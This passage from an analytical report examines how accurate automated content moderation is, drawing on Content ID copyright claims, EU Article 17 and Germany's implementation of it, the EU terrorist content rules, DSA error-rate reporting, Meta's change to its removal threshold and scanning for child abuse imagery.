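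Uploaders overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader whenever the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire, so an uploader can win without anyone finding the claim wrong. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the claimants explicitly released 8 and let the other 21 expire. Some of those claimants may have been in the right but thought the video too unimportant to pursue.

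Two articles on the Kluwer Copyright Blog drew opposite conclusions from YouTube's first copyright transparency report, which covered the first half of 2021. *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) argues that unjustified claims are rare in Content ID because YouTube admits only professional rightsholders with a working knowledge of copyright. *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* takes the same figures as proof that over-blocking is real. Uploaders overturned roughly 2.2 million claims in those six months. Both articles could be right, since a tiny percentage of several hundred million claims can still affect many people.

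It is harder to know how many wrong claims go undisputed. In a white paper quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, EFF argues that video makers depend so heavily on YouTube that they avoid anything that might endanger their accounts. They give up the revenue, or edit lawful videos until the filter stops matching them. They have good reason to be cautious, since the appeals process can end in a strike, and many videos earn too little to be worth a dispute.

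Uploaders contest 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders request through YouTube's ordinary web form, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. The web form may attract worse claims, since YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the requests probably came from people falsely claiming ownership. Uploaders also have more reason to object to a web-form request, because it takes the video down, whereas most Content ID claims only redirect the revenue. These figures do not show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

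The best test of whether the claims are accurate would be for copyright lawyers with no stake in the outcome to check a random sample of undisputed ones. If almost all held up, the low dispute rate would reflect accuracy. YouTube has the records to run this check. Outsiders can instead upload material whose legal status they already know and see what the filter does.

### An audit with known answers

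Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and a piece of music, and kept them private so that only the software would respond. One group contained 4,000 commercial recordings, all in copyright. Another contained 790 recordings that nobody should have claimed, because the compositions were out of copyright and the performers had released the recordings under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID.

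| | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in copyright | 2,186 (55%) | 1,814 (45%) |
| Recordings nobody should claim | 359 (45%) | 431 (55%) |

The fingerprinting was good at identifying works. On commercial recordings, 97.9% of the claims identified the right work. On the free classical recordings, 93% of the claims identified the right composition, but every one attributed the performance to somebody else's recording. Two musicians who play the same Bach suite from the same score sound much alike, and the software tended to match a new performance to a recording already in its collection.

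Classical music is probably close to the worst case for this kind of error, so the 45% does not apply to YouTube as a whole. The overall share of wrong claims can be very low even with that 45%. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos containing music, and the filter treats each type as it did in the audit. The shares in the first column are invented.

| Uploads nobody should claim | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Wrong claims as a share of all claims |
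|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,410 | 45 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4,919 | 454 | 8.5% |

In the first row, a filter that wrongly claims almost half of all free recordings is still right more than 99% of the time, because there are so few free recordings. The opposite happens with illegal content, where violations are rare and most flags are false. Content ID would therefore seem unreliable to a pianist who uploads public-domain works but excellent to a record label.

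The audit also offers weak evidence that people leave wrong claims unchallenged. About 2.1% of the claims on commercial recordings named the wrong work, four times the share of claims that uploaders dispute across YouTube. The comparison is rough, partly because some of these claims may have been correct matches to badly labelled reference files. Uploaders probably leave such claims alone because someone who has used a song without permission has little reason to care which company collects the money.

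Many of the errors came from information rightsholders had entered. YouTube does not require them to state when a copyright expires, so a claim can stay active after the copyright has ended. Arnórsson and colleagues also tested early twentieth-century compositions still protected in Europe, some of which are in the public domain in the United States. Of the claims on works in the US public domain, 49% applied in the United States anyway, compared with 62% of the claims on works still protected there. Rightsholders seem to choose the countries where their claims apply for a composer's whole catalogue rather than for each work.

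The filter can also find only recordings that somebody has registered. For recordings of average popularity, it claimed about 90% of those from the three major label groups but 58% of those from independent labels, and the gap was widest for obscure tracks. Smaller labels often reach Content ID only through distributors that charge a fee or take a share of the revenue. Some may have decided that it wasn't worth the cost, so a missed recording doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube shut the artist out.

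Major studios have complaints too. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads with over 250 million views in total. One was the 2025 remake of *Lilo & Stitch*, which more than 200,000 people had watched within days of its release. A YouTube spokesperson answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that figure does not measure how many it had missed.

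### Why a match cannot identify a parody

The audit did not test quotation or parody, which pose a more basic problem. A fingerprint records how something sounds or looks, but whether a use is lawful depends on why the uploader used the material, how much they took, what they added, and which country's law applies. Fifteen seconds of a song can be lawful in a review and infringing in a compilation, yet the fingerprint is the same. A musical parody usually keeps the tune and changes the words, so the melody comparison would pick it up.

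Better fingerprinting would match borrowed passages more reliably, but it would not help filters recognise copyright exceptions. A language model could interpret the commentary around a clip, but it would still need information about licences and national exceptions. *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026) concludes that filters cannot yet meaningfully account for copyright exceptions, and that false positives are therefore probably more common than YouTube's dispute figures suggest.

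Human review is supposed to make up for the limits of automated matching, but it doesn't always. Weinberg (2020) describes a video that Content ID matched because it contained clips from other works. The uploaders disputed the claim and explained what the video was and why it used the clips, but the claimant rejected the dispute. Weinberg finds it hard to imagine that anyone familiar with copyright law watched the video before the claimant rejected the dispute.

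Nobody outside YouTube can say how many lawful parodies disappear from the site. *This Video is Unavailable* tracked 1,839 music-video parodies first collected in 2012, and found that opaque automated systems made it difficult to study how rightsholders behaved. A later study, described in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024), examined 83,676 videos in Germany and France. YouTube attributed many of the removals to "unknown reasons" or to the deletion of the uploader's account. The researchers argue that copyright was often the indirect cause, so the stated reasons understate how many videos were removed because of it.

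### Article 17

YouTube built Content ID under pressure from lawsuits, but no statute required it to. European platforms were then generally safe from liability if they removed infringing material once they knew about it. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive changed this by treating the platform itself as the one making users' uploads available to the public. Without a licence, the platform is liable unless it can show that it

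- made its best efforts to obtain permission from the rightsholder
- made its best efforts, by high professional standards, to keep specific works off the service once rightsholders had supplied the necessary information
- removed works promptly after receiving a notice, and made its best efforts to stop anyone from uploading them again.

Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties. What counts as best efforts also depends on a service's size and the cost of the available tools.

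The conditions do not mention filters, but it is hard to see how a large platform could meet them without one. To keep a particular song off its service, the platform has to compare each upload with that song before publishing it. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul the article for this reason. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU agreed that large services have to use automated recognition tools, and noted that none of the article's defenders could suggest an alternative at the hearing.

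EFF had warned against making such filters compulsory. It argued that competitors could not afford to build an equivalent of Content ID or to pay rightsholders on the same scale, so a mandate would entrench YouTube's dominance.

### The Court's condition

The Court nevertheless upheld Article 17. It first held the EU's legislators responsible for the restriction on free expression, even though private companies do the blocking, because the liability rule leads directly to filtering. A filter that stops an upload before anyone sees it is a prior restraint on speech. European human rights law permits prior restraints only within a particularly tight legal framework, and the need for safeguards is even greater when software makes the decision.

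Poland argued that licensing and removal after notice would be enough. The Court accepted that this would restrict speech less, but found that it would also protect copyright less effectively. In deciding whether the restriction was proportionate, the Court relied on the difference between two of the article's duties. A platform need only make its best efforts to keep infringing works off its service, but it must ensure that lawful uploads are not blocked. The Court repeated its earlier ruling that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that the law cannot require platforms to block anything they could identify as unlawful only through an independent assessment.

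The judges pointed to other safeguards. Platforms are liable only for works that rightsholders have identified, and they must offer users a complaints procedure with human review. Users can also go to an out-of-court body or a judge. Brieske and Peukert write in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* that the Commission's guidance, the Court's adviser and the judgment all support limiting automatic blocking to obvious infringements, because a complaint after the fact is not enough to protect lawful uploads.

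This would rule out a filter that blocks every match, however short. But the Court did not examine any actual filter or set a maximum acceptable error rate. EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* raises the question of who has to prove that a filter fails the test. If the user does, the platform holds most of the evidence. A film studio can afford to sue over missed copies, whereas few people would go to court over a blocked parody. In the threshold formula, the judgment raises the legal cost of a false positive, but a platform will respond only if it expects somebody to enforce the judgment.

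The judgment may also have little effect on the most common type of claim, which redirects a video's revenue to the claimant. Article 17 forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads, but a monetised video stays available even when its revenue goes to the wrong person.

### Germany's fifteen seconds

Germany had tried to solve the problem before the Court ruled. Its law on platforms' copyright liability, in force since August 2021, replaces part of the legal judgement with criteria that software can measure. Brieske and Peukert explain that an upload counts as presumably lawful, and must go online, if it uses less than half of any matched work (or a whole image), combines that material with something else, and makes only minor use of it. A use is minor if it earns the uploader little or nothing and takes no more than 15 seconds of film or audio, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of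 an image.

If the extract is too long to be minor but passes the first two tests, the platform must tell the uploader about the match and let them flag the use as legally permitted. The upload then goes online, and the platform informs the rightsholder, who can file a complaint, which may take up to a week to resolve. For valuable material such as a new film, a trusted rightsholder can use a "red button" procedure to have the upload blocked immediately, but only after a person has reviewed it. Platforms must exclude users and rightsholders who abuse these options.

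Under the German rules, a minor or flagged use normally stays online during a dispute and comes down only if the rightsholder wins. An ordinary filter keeps the video offline in the meantime, and a satirical video about this week's news may be worthless by the time the uploader wins. The drawback of the German approach is that some infringing clips will be online for a few days, and a 14-second extract may get through even if it has nothing to do with quotation or parody.

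The presumption would do little for the classical musicians in the audit. If a musician uploads a complete performance of a Bach suite and the filter mistakes it for a commercial recording, the musician appears to have used an entire protected work and added nothing. The German thresholds deal with lawful borrowing, but this musician has borrowed nothing from the claimant.

It is also unclear how far platforms followed the law. Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, between July and November 2021. They compared the services' terms and help pages with six of the law's duties and found only a few changes. All the services except Twitter had already mentioned some way to submit works for automated moderation. Terms and conditions may not accurately describe what the software does, and the last documents date from less than four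 months after the law took effect. The documents still matter because users can hardly rely on a flagging option that the platform never mentions.

### The $23 million royalty claim

In the most lucrative known abuse of Content ID, two men posed as rightsholders. In November 2021 an American grand jury charged Webster Batista and Jose Teran with 30 counts, including wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Both pleaded guilty to some of the counts. According to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023), Teran admitted that the two had set up MediaMuv to steal royalties. They falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 song titles and received about $23.4 million.

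Content ID had probably matched the songs correctly, but the owner's name was false. The system takes that name from whoever supplies the reference file. YouTube restricts access to Content ID partly to prevent this kind of abuse, but MediaMuv went through a trusted third-party company that already had access, as TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports. Smaller labels and independent artists use the same kind of intermediary to protect their work.

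The dispute process was unlikely to expose the fraud. The money averaged less than $470 per title, which an artist might never miss. Fans who had uploaded the songs didn't own them either, so they had little reason to object to a claim. YouTube has a procedure for ownership conflicts between Content ID partners, but an independent musician who isn't a partner cannot easily use it. Recordings that the filter doesn't protect are also the safest to steal, because no genuine owner has registered a competing claim. YouTube's statistics would have counted most of these false claims as undisputed.

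Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46. Hundreds of artists later came forward, and the court ordered the two to pay $3.3 million in restitution, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*.

False claims continue on a smaller scale. In the audit, one music publisher, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on free classical recordings, more than twice as many as any other claimant. Its claims, and those of affiliated claimants, relied on wrong information about composers. One credited Béla Bartók, who died in 1945, with a piece Joseph Haydn composed over 200 years ago. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with false assertion of copyright, though one cannot tell from the claims alone whether it was deliberate or careless.

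Opening Content ID to more rightsholders would help it detect more independent music but would also let more people make false claims. As one option, Arnórsson and colleagues suggest letting small rightsholders use the matching tools to find copies of their work, but requiring them to pass stricter checks before they can block a video or collect its revenue.

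## Terrorist content and platforms' self-reported error rates in the European Union

European copyright law effectively requires large platforms to filter uploads. For terrorist propaganda, the EU expressly declined to make automated tools compulsory, but platforms use them anyway. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how accurate their tools are, and TikTok reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. Such a figure can depend mostly on how many users appeal, so it may stay high even if the platform removes a lot of acceptable material.

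### Removal orders and "specific measures"

The EU's regulation on terrorist content has applied since June 2022 to services that store what users share with the public. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, terrorist content includes material that incites or threatens terrorist offences, recruits for a terrorist group, or explains how to make weapons for an attack. Glorifying past attacks counts as incitement if it creates a danger that someone will commit another. Material shared for journalism, education, art or research does not count, so whether a video is terrorist content can depend on why it was shared.

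A national authority can order a firm to remove terrorist content within one hour. A firm that has never received an order from that authority normally gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, according to *Further determinations made under Terrorist Content Online Regulation (TCOR)* (2025), a notice from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

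An authority can also declare a service "exposed to terrorist content", for example after two final removal orders within 12 months. The firm must then take "specific measures" to protect the service and report on them within three months, then annually. It chooses the measures, which could be extra staff, a better reporting button or detection software. The regulation rules out any obligation to use automated tools. Britain's regulator, by contrast, names hash matching as a technology for terrorist content. A firm that chooses technical measures must add safeguards, particularly human oversight, to avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content.

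The regulation also rules out a general duty to monitor what users post, and the Digital Services Act bans such duties for all kinds of illegal content. A government may still require a service to deal with particular illegal material. The ban restricts only governments, so a firm can still choose to scan every upload.

### Why firms automate anyway

A platform can meet the one-hour deadline without a detector, because each order contains the exact web address of the item. It mainly needs someone on duty at night. But two orders can bring years of supervision, so platforms have a strong reason to avoid receiving any. Ireland, where many American platforms have their European headquarters, declared TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram exposed to terrorist content in 2024, and Pinterest and WhatsApp's Channels in October 2025. The surest way to avoid an order is to delete the material before the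 police find it, which only software can do on a service with millions of uploads a day.

The most detailed account of these incentives is *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) carried out at the European Commission's request. FRA interviewed 62 people, including officials who apply the regulation, employees of hosting companies, and academic and civil-society experts. It does not present them as a representative sample, and it did not test any detectors. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how wrongful removals happen, but they cannot establish how common those removals are.

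Interviewees from several of these groups expected the regulation to push firms towards automation even though no authority can demand it. A firm under supervision has to show that its measures work, and detection software is an obvious thing to point to. Some interviewees also thought the regulation encouraged the general monitoring that it forbids governments from requiring, since a detector has to examine every video to find new copies of one execution video. Legally, the firm is free to choose whether to use such a detector, though it may have few realistic alternatives.

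Some officials saw nothing wrong with this, and one told FRA that pressure on providers had improved their moderation. Others doubted that two orders were a sensible trigger, because a very large platform will almost inevitably host some terrorist content even if it tries hard to remove it.

Formal orders are a small part of the pressure on firms. Member states issued more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, alongside almost 190,000 referrals, according to a Commission evaluation described in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). In a referral, the police point out an item and the firm decides whether it breaks the firm's own rules. Germany's police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482, because firms were removing more items after a referral, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency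 Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). Referrals are faster and leave the firm free to refuse, but they lack the legal safeguards attached to orders. FRA found that some firms might comply without meaningfully assessing the item because they feared an order would follow.

Most terrorist content never reaches either stage because platforms find it first with their own detectors and remove it under their terms and conditions, which are broader than the legal definition.

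### Ten seconds to recognise a false alarm

Company employees told FRA that a person generally checks what a classifier flags before the platform removes it. But other interviewees with moderation experience said platforms automatically delete hash matches and content that their classifiers rate as clear enough, such as an image of a headless body. One interviewee said that during high-risk events such as large protests, a platform may take down everything its software flags and review it afterwards. The review can take 24 hours, by which time a call to join a demonstration is useless.

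When outsourced moderators do review an item, they may have only 10 to 20 seconds, and some can pass only a limited number of doubtful cases to specialists. That is enough time to recognise an Islamic State recruitment video, but probably not to decide whether someone writing about the Taliban in an unfamiliar dialect is praising them or describing life in Kabul. One civil-society expert said that moderators in this position press "Remove" because "that's the safer thing". For the moderator, as for the firm, a missed terrorist video is much more likely to cause trouble than a deleted comment.

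Companies have also reduced the staff who could catch such errors. A study for the Dutch government by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes concern that large technology firms are investing heavily in automated detection while cutting their teams of human moderators.

Some officials thought firms would avoid over-removal because their business depends on people posting. That seems plausible for popular accounts, but a platform loses very little money when it wrongly deletes posts by a few thousand refugees. The regulation makes authorities responsible for checking that specific measures respect users' rights. Some of the officials responsible told FRA that this would be integral to their assessment. Others said that national law did not give them the task, or doubted that they had the training for it. "We are not experts in that area; we implement the regulation,"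 one said. A supervisor who checks only whether terrorist content remains online will push firms towards lower thresholds for removal.

### Arabic speakers and the far right

FRA's interviewees widely agreed that Muslims and Arabic speakers are at greater risk of having their content wrongly removed. Arabic has many dialects, in which the same word can mean different things. Meta, for instance, treated the word *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", as praise when users applied it to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found this approach too broad and disproportionate.

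Whether a post is flagged depends on its subject as well as its language. Detectors rely on lists of mostly jihadist organisations, so they will flag a journalist covering Hezbollah more often than one covering a neo-Nazi network. Civil-society experts say some people have responded by avoiding certain topics or respelling words. Propagandists also respell words, so a platform that adapts its detector to catch them may flag the cautious users too.

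Far-right material gets less attention from both authorities and platforms. The vast majority of removal orders concern jihadist content, which may partly be because European security services regard jihadism as a key danger. But Tech Against Terrorism has found that platforms remove a smaller share of far-right terrorist material than of jihadist material even after someone has flagged it. Automated detection plays no part in the decision at that stage, so better software alone would not close the gap. As explanations, interviewees pointed to the American approach to free speech and the growing political acceptance of far-right views.

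The worst known losses to automated removal came before the regulation, when YouTube lost human rights footage that included activists' films of the war in Syria. The detectors' task was nearly impossible because a resident's film and an armed group's film of the same attack may show the same flags, weapons and bodies. Researchers also need the perpetrators' own videos, which can be the best evidence of who committed a crime, but a hash match cannot distinguish an archive's copy from a supporter's. The Syrian Archive, a project of the non-governmental organisation Mnemonic, keeps separate copies so that a platform's decision doesn't destroy the record.

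The regulation addresses part of this problem. Firms must preserve content they remove under an order or a specific measure for six months, or longer if a court or authority asks. They may use the preserved material only for appeals and complaints, or for preventing and prosecuting terrorist offences. Archives and historians have no right of access to it. The duty does not cover content that platforms remove purely under their own terms, which accounts for most removals.

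### Languages with little training data

FRA's interviewees also reported poor results for African and Asian languages, languages with multiple dialects, and languages not written in Latin script. Companies invest unevenly across languages, partly because pressure from regulators comes mostly from Europe and the United States. A European law can therefore improve moderation in German while doing little for Somali speakers, including those who live in Germany.

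Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group, explained in *Lost in Translation* (2023) why multilingual language models can fail in languages with little training text. Developers train these models on many languages at once and rely on patterns learned from English to carry over to the smaller languages. This helps, but it also carries over assumptions from English that may not fit. Much of the available text in the smaller languages is also poor, and some of it is bad machine translation. Tests may miss these problems if developers translate an English test set instead of collecting posts by native speakers.

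In a later study of Maghrebi Arabic, which is spoken in North Africa, the group looked at the people who review content. Companies often assigned moderators posts from across the Arab world, including posts in dialects they did not know well. Those moderators' decisions can become training data, so if they misread a Moroccan expression, the next classifier may learn to make the same mistake.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much. FRA found that firms' reports under the terrorist content regulation do not break down removals and complaints by language or region, and often do not separate terrorism from broader categories such as "violent content". A detector can have a low global error rate and still have a high one in a single dialect. If it wrongly removes 1% of flagged posts in languages that make up 98% of its flags, and 40% in the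 rest, its overall error rate is still under 2%. FRA has recommended separate figures for the EU, broken down by categories such as language. The regulation may change soon, since the Commission announced a revision in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

### The accuracy figures that platforms publish

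The Digital Services Act has its own reporting rules, which cover all kinds of content. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services on the list publish moderation figures twice a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems.

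The Act did not define an error, so platforms used different definitions. TikTok's "error rate" was the proportion of videos and advertisements that it reinstated after an appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine*. Platforms also classified automation differently. Pinterest sorted decisions into manual, automated and hybrid, while Google used "self-detection", "external detection" and "unknown detection", which makes the software's role hard to isolate. Amazon, Bing and Snapchat gave no such breakdown. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that reports often listed removals, complaints and automated deletions as separate totals, so readers could not work out how many complaints concerned automated deletions.

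The Commission responded with a common template. The first reports to use it in full covered the second half of 2025 and were due in February 2026. Under the template, platforms report precision and recall, which is a real improvement, as Maynard's *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* acknowledges. But each platform still measures them against its own rules. A firm that bans only explicit slurs has an easier detection task than one that also bans subtler insults, so it may report better figures for "hate speech" even if its detector is worse.

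TikTok's figures show how much reported error rates depend on the method. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that the company removed 27.8 million items in the first half of the year with 99.2% accuracy. For the second half, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, it reported removing 112 million items. Software handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those automated decisions proved accurate, which implies about 2.5 million wrong decisions. The apparent error rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4%, but the two percentages cannot show whether the detector got worse, because the second total included comments for the first time and the reporting template had changed.

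### Why successful appeals undercount mistakes

An error rate based on appeals is the product of three quantities:

reported error rate = w × a × s

Here w is the share of removals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly affected users who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that the platform grants. (The formula ignores correct removals that the platform reverses by mistake.) The public wants to know w, but the platform reports the product of all three. If s is 80%, platforms with very different detectors can report the same 99.2%.

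| Removals that are wrong | Wrongly affected users who appeal | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.2% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 99.2% |

The share of removals that are mistaken, w, differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of acceptable content that is removed. When Meta announced its new moderation policy in January 2025, it said that its daily removals made up less than 1% of new content and that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Those figures put w at 10% to 20%, or precision at 80% to 90%, and the false-positive rate at no more than about 0.2%, and a company could truthfully publish either number.

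Removals of terrorist content probably have an unusually low appeal rate. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that hosting firms in Germany removed 10,562 items in 2025 as a result of specific measures. Users complained about 42 of these removals and got their content back in seven cases, which would imply an error rate of 0.07%. There may well have been so few complaints because the removals were overwhelmingly correct, since actual propagandists have little reason to complain. But a person whose comment on Gaza was removed under a terrorism rule may also stay silent to avoid drawing attention to it.

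Error rates based on appeals can also mislead when successful appeals rise. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy reasonably infers that at least some of the additional actions were wrongful removals. An error rate calculated by TikTok's method would have barely changed, because successful appeals and removals grew at similar rates.

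A firm can improve such a figure by making appeals harder, without improving its detector. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, 2025). FRA's interviewees described further obstacles across the industry. Some platforms automatically close an appeal that nobody has handled within a set time, such as 48 hours, and leave the content offline. Some let the software that flagged a post also decide the appeal, so it is likely to repeat its mistake. A platform may also block a user's whole account over alleged terrorist content, which can make it difficult to appeal. Firms may do these things only to save money, but each one lowers a or s and so raises the reported accuracy.

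### What a random sample would cost

As with undisputed copyright claims, a better test is to have reviewers who don't know the original decision recheck a random sample of removals. If 10% of removals are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of that. This would take a few reviewers perhaps a week, which is little work for a company that removes millions of items a month. The reviewers would need to be competent in the relevant languages, and some posts are ambiguous enough for experts to disagree.

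Recall is harder to measure because violations are rare among the posts that stay up. If 3 in 10,000 of those posts break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain three violations on average but could contain none or six. Platforms can instead sample more heavily from posts the detector gave middling scores and correct for this in the calculation. They then need to review fewer posts, but the estimate will still be poor for the violations the detector misses most badly, those it gives very low scores.

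Davy, who used to work on such measurements at the design platform Canva, says companies already measure their systems this way internally. In 2019 an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall, and warned against treating reversals on appeal as the only measure of accuracy. Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. The EU then wrote reporting rules that closely resembled what platforms were already publishing voluntarily, and put the list of measures into the Act itself, where it is hard to change. Davy wrote before the first reports on the new template came out, and the template has resolved part of the complaint. But regulators still receive the platform's calculation without the sample someone else would need to repeat it.

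### The database, the auditors and the dispute bodies

The Commission also runs a public database in which platforms must explain individual moderation decisions. Much of this enormous database has little to do with speech. Maynard found that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of entries, nearly all of them product listings. The database includes the stated reason for each decision but omits the deleted post, so researchers cannot judge whether the decision was right.

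They can at least compare what a company reports in different places. *Trading nuance for scale* cites research on X, which reported to the database that it moderated entirely by hand but described automated tools in its transparency reports. At least one of these accounts must have been wrong or incomplete. Researchers could compare them without access to X's systems, much as staff found TD Bank's gap by comparing the coverage of two pieces of software. This method can expose contradictions, but it can't detect a mistake that a company repeats in both places.

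Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Davy finds that in the first rounds, auditors did not examine in depth how to measure a moderation system's effectiveness. Maynard adds that no outside auditor has to confirm the individual numbers in a transparency report. KPMG (2026), in a comparison of the published audit reports, notes that the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025, although the Commission had designated both in mid-2024. Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency is meaningful only if outsiders can verify it, and the Act has so far produced much more disclosure than verification. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data, which could help, but this provision is too new to have produced much.

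Users who lose an appeal can take the case to a certified out-of-court dispute body. One of these, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. This rate cannot be applied to removals in general, because people bring a second appeal when they feel strongly that they are right, and the body accepts only disputes within its remit. Many of the rulings also went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content for review.

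The error rate among disputed cases is therefore a poor guide to the overall error rate. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, of which 20,000 are wrong, and users take 1,000 removals to a dispute body, of which 750 are wrong. The body will rightly overturn 75% of the decisions it reviews, though only 2% of all the removals were wrong. Its rulings are more useful for finding patterns. Fifty successful disputes over the same Arabic word would be good evidence of a fault, whatever the overall error rate.

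### What happened when Meta raised its threshold

In January 2025, Meta began requiring more confidence before removing content, which offered a rare chance to see the effects of deliberately changing the threshold. The company also said it would mostly wait for users to report less serious violations. The theory predicts fewer wrongful removals and more violations left online.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases partly to people sharing more violating content, and the increase in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

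Supporters of the change could say that Meta halved its mistakes in exchange for one extra violation in every several thousand views. Critics could point out that violent content rose by more than a third, and that even a tiny share of Facebook's views is a very large number. The harm also can't be subtracted from the benefit, because Meta measured mistakes in decisions and harm in views. It didn't explain how it had counted the mistakes.

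The change has serious weaknesses as an experiment. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme at about the same time. When a company loosens its rules, some posts stop counting as violations even though nobody has removed them. The starting point was also unusual. In late 2024, Meta's removals of nudity doubled and more of its users won their appeals, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal. A cleaner test would have raised the threshold for a random half of posts and had the same reviewers check samples from both halves. Meta could have done this without telling anyone outside the company.

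The results also can't be applied to terrorism, the area where EU law puts the most pressure on platforms to remove too much, because Meta kept using automated systems to look proactively for the most serious violations and named terrorism as one of them.

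## Scanning for child sexual abuse material

Almost any copy of a known image of child sexual abuse is illegal, so the reason someone shared it hardly matters. A terrorist video can also be news or evidence, so a detector would have to take that reason into account. Software recognises copies of known abuse images very reliably. It is much less reliable with new images and with messages, and most of the disputes about scanning concern those.

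### What reports lead to

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that forwards the reports to police around the world. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its staff escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. In over 800 reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child.

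Only about 5,700 reports came directly from victims. Abused children are often too young or too frightened to complain, so a system that relied on complaints would miss nearly all cases. Scanning also helps victims whose abuse ended long ago. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files sent to NCMEC.

In Britain, platforms' referrals to the National Crime Agency reached almost 100,000 in 2025, and police arrest about 1,000 suspects and safeguard about 1,200 children a month. Indiana's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, opened 3,164 investigations, made nearly 500 arrests and rescued more than 120 children, according to the radio station WIBC. VermontBiz's *AG Clark marks National Child Abuse Prevention Month* reports 1,082 tips, 293 completed investigations and 41 prosecutions in Vermont in 2024.

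These totals probably include cases that began in other ways, for instance with a victim or an undercover officer. Austria's count is narrower, covering only children identified from NCMEC reports. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a review of scanning in the EU, records that Austrian police identified six such children in 2024 from about 18,000 reports. A single report can end years of abuse, and comparing fingerprints takes little computation and reveals nothing to the company about the pictures that don't match. One victim found per 3,000 reports is therefore a better return here than it would be for most crimes.

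### Known images and new ones

NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million fingerprints, and 78 companies used it. The European Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, wrongly matches no more than 1 image in 50 billion. The estimate comes from 2019 congressional testimony by Hany Farid, who helped develop the tool, but even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, false matches would be rare.

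Companies need a classifier to detect new images. Thorn, an American non-profit organisation that supplies detection software, says its classifier can be set to 99% precision. The Commission's review equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but both figures can be correct only if about a tenth of the images scanned are illegal. The real proportion on a general-purpose service is far lower. In 2023 Microsoft scanned over 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, or roughly 1 in 370,000.

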